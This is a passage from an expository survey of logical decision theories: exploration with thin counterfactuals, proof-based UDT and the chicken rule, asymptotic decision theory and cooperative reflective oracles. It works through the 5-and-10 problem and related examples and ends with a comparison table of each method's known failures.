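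Suppose the agent earns 2 dollars for option 1 and 1 dollar for option 0, and a hidden coin flip adds either 8 dollars or nothing. The agent sees one of six coloured lights, one for each combination of the coin and the draw (no override, forced to take 1, forced to take 0). It can tell from the prior which two colours mean "no override". But to evaluate option 0 after seeing one of these, it also needs to know which "forced to take 0" colour goes with the same side of the coin. A thin counterfactual is Stiennon's term for a guess about how the colours match up.

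Given such a guess, the agent evaluates an option in three steps:

1. It infers the hidden state from the colour it sees.
2. It forgets the colour but remembers the state. The colour had revealed that no override would happen, so every option now has a positive probability again.
3. It conditions on taking the option.

The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the option's utility when the draw forces it and its utility when the agent chooses it. The agent uses whichever guess gives it the highest expected utility according to the prior.

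The 5-and-10 problem has only one hidden state, so the agent doesn't have to guess it. The agent learns what each bill is worth from the forced choices, and takes the 10 whenever it is free to choose.

Stiennon proved that the agent's estimates are usually accurate for the options it takes. When no override happens, the estimate for the chosen option is within 4·Umax·√ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − √ε, where Umax is the largest size a payoff can have. For example, if ε is 0.0001, the error is at most 4 percent of Umax at least 99 percent of the time.

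He also stated an optimality theorem: the agent does as well as any agent could under the same overrides. The argument is that the correct guess predicts the best achievable utility, and the agent picks the guess with the highest prediction. But this treats the predicted utility as equal to the utility the agent gets, which is only approximately true.

The coloured lights example shows the gap. The agent should always choose option 1, which is a dollar better with or without the bonus. But if it did, the prior would contain no cases where it freely chose option 0. It could then mistake the "no override, no bonus" light for the one that means it is forced to take option 0 with the bonus. Under this mistaken guess, option 0 is worth 9 dollars, while under the correct guess the agent can expect at most 2. The agent would adopt the mistaken guess and take option 0, so always choosing option 1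 is not a fixed point. With ε at 0.01, the agent chooses option 0 after about 3.5 percent of these lights, just often enough to bring its estimate for option 0 down to about 2 dollars.

Picking beliefs by how much utility they predict is a kind of wishful thinking, constrained only by the agent's own record. But the accuracy bound implies that the agent falls short of the optimum by at most a fixed multiple of Umax·√ε, so the theorem is true in the limit of rare exploration.

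Stiennon acknowledged that his agent fails at counterfactual mugging, where the best policy accepts a loss in one situation for a gain in another. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version in which the agent learns a random bit and then chooses between the 5 and the 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided that a predictor that doesn't know the bit expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 after a 0 and the 10 after a 1. But an agent that has seen a 0 can no longer get the reward, so it takes the 10. The predictor expects this, so the agent doesn't get the reward when the bit is 1.

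### What exploration costs

Occasional exploration costs only a few cents per decision in the 5-and-10 problem, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

The paper's more serious objection to exploration is that a forced action is harder to predict than a chosen one. Suppose the agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus 100 dollars times the probability a predictor assigns to its taking the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither can foresee when exploration will happen. If the agent nearly always takes the 5, it usually gets about 105 dollars. When exploration occasionally makes it take the 10, it gets about 110, because the prediction stays the same. The agent therefore learns to take the 10, the predictor learns to expect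 this, and the agent ends up with about 10 dollars. Similarly, an agent that starts out cooperating with an opponent who tries to imitate it finds its random defections profitable and learns to defect.

Making exploration rarer reduces the losses from bad actions, but a forced action is still uncorrelated with the prediction, however rare it is. COEDT's trembles, by contrast, cause no loss in the limit and can be correlated with the prediction. Other agents can also punish actual exploration, as the troll does in one version of Troll Bridge.

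However, an advantage of forced actions being independent is that a correlated failure elsewhere in the world can't distort an explorer's estimate for an option. Such a distortion can leave COEDT with the worse of two prizes.

### Proofs instead of probabilities

Proof-based UDT uses proofs instead of probabilities. The version that Soares and Fallenstein describe goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy that can be proved to lead to that outcome in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It adopts the first policy it finds. This requires a halting oracle rather than a reflective one. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent finds a proof that taking the 10 yields 10 dollars, so it takes the 10.

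Such an agent has to avoid proving that it won't take some option, because it could then prove anything about what would happen if it did. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always takes the lowest of three prizes. One can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't take the middle prize, and hence that if it did, it would get the top one. An agent can protect itself with the chicken rule, which makes it take any option that it proves it won't take. According to Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order*, this rule is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

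But the rule gives the untaken options a strange meaning. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so there are mathematical structures that satisfy all its axioms but in which the statement "arithmetic proves a contradiction" is true. The agent takes the untaken options only in these structures, and it does so because of the chicken rule. Taylor raised this possibility in a comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

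*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a problem in which this affects the agent's choice. Option 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10. If it found one, arithmetic could prove that the agent takes option 1, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. So arithmetic proves that if the agent takes option 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. The agent takes option 2 and gets 5, although arithmetic is consistent (as nearly everyone believes) and option 1 seemingly would have paid 10.

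### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is for agents that learn with a logical inductor. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which is a function from strategies to payoffs. It discards any hypothesis that gives the wrong payoff for the agent's own strategy. From the rest, it picks the hypothesis with the highest possible payoff and follows the strategy that gives that payoff. If the actual payoff is lower than predicted, this counts as evidence against the hypothesis next time. An agent with the true hypothesis on its list therefore learns to take the 10 without exploring. It can also learn to take one box against a predictor weaker than itself, because the true hypothesis feeds the same strategy to both the agent and the predictor.

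The optimism causes trouble when the list is infinite. Suppose a button always gives the agent an electric shock, and for every n the list includes the hypothesis that the button gives a shock on the first n presses and a reward on every press after that. However many shocks the agent has had, some hypothesis predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

An ADT agent can also regret its choices even with a short list. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and one box is shiny and worth $10 in itself. At equilibrium, the agent takes the shiny box 50.5 percent of the time and earns about $5, while it correctly hypothesizes that a program fixed on either box would average $505.

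The game of Chicken is a counterexample to an early conjecture that ADT learns to do as well as the best strategy under the true hypothesis. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* repairs the result by adding a filter that passes a hypothesis only if feeding it an action gives about the same payoff as conditioning on the agent's taking that action. The filter multiplies each discrepancy by the probability that the agent acts on that hypothesis, so a meaningless estimate about something the agent never does has almost no effect. With this filter and some further conditions, the agent's average shortfall goes to zero. The proof doesn't extend to a list of hypotheses that grows over time, mainly because it is hard to guarantee that the true hypothesis keeps passing the filter.

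### Choosing among reflective oracles

Using a cooperative oracle does not change how the agent defines its counterfactuals. A cooperative oracle is an ordinary reflective oracle, selected because its fixed point is good for the players. This criterion provides the kind of rule that was missing for choosing among several reflective oracles when each makes the agent do something different.

The natural criterion is Pareto optimality: no other reflective oracle makes some player better off without making another worse off. This excludes too little if it is applied to all players at once. If a jailer wants two prisoners to serve as long as possible, every outcome of their Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto optimal, because any gain for the prisoners is a loss for the jailer. The definition is therefore based on whose programs and payoffs depend on whom. A change of oracle counts as an improvement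 for a player if that player gains, nobody the player depends on loses, and nobody outside the player's influence is affected. The jailer depends on the prisoners but not vice versa, so the jailer's losses don't block an improvement for the prisoners. There is a single reflective oracle that is optimal in this sense for every self-contained game with finitely many players, and is a limit of optimal oracles for everyone else.

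The 5-and-10 problem has two fixed points for an EDT agent, and the cooperative oracle picks the one where the agent takes the 10. It also makes the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor repeats its query. Trembles remove that fixed point if the calls are independent. But the agent's estimates for the options it rejects are still undefined, so the cooperative oracle leads it to good choices without giving it a good reason for them.

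Selection only helps if the players' programs have more than one fixed point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only fixed point for CDT agents is mutual defection. If each player instead cooperates with the same probability as the other, every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and the oracle selects cooperation with probability 1. But if one player cooperates slightly less often than the other, mutual defection is again the only fixed point. A player who matches the other's probability also cooperates with an opponent who would cooperate regardless, and so misses the payoff of 3 from defecting. Nobody has found a single rule, comparable to maximising expected utility, that produces suitable programs for every game.

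EDT agents have too many fixed points for the criterion to single one out. With an ordinary reflective oracle, each player can be certain that it will cooperate or certain that it will defect, because its estimate for the other move is then undefined. One player cooperating while the other defects is therefore a fixed point. It is also Pareto optimal, because any change would make the defector worse off, so a cooperative oracle may select it even though the cooperator gets 0.

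### The methods side by side

| Method | World imagined for an option the agent doesn't take | 5-and-10 problem | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the world receives an action that the agent's program didn't return | takes the 10 | defects against an exact copy |
| Masked oracle | the answer to the agent's query changes, and no other answer does | takes the 10 | defects against a rewritten copy |
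| Exploration with thin counterfactuals | a random draw forces the option in the same hidden state | takes the 10 unless forced to take the 5 | gives up the reward in counterfactual mugging |
| Proof-based UDT | arithmetic proves a contradiction | takes the 10 | rejects an option that pays if arithmetic is consistent |
| ADT | a hypothesis receives a different strategy as its input | learns to take the 10 | with an infinite list, keeps pressing a harmful button |
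| EDT with a cooperative oracle | undefined | takes the 10 | may leave one player cooperating alone |
| COEDT | the oracle is slightly wrong, and the agent acts on a wrong answer | takes the 10 | correlated errors can support the worse of two prizes |
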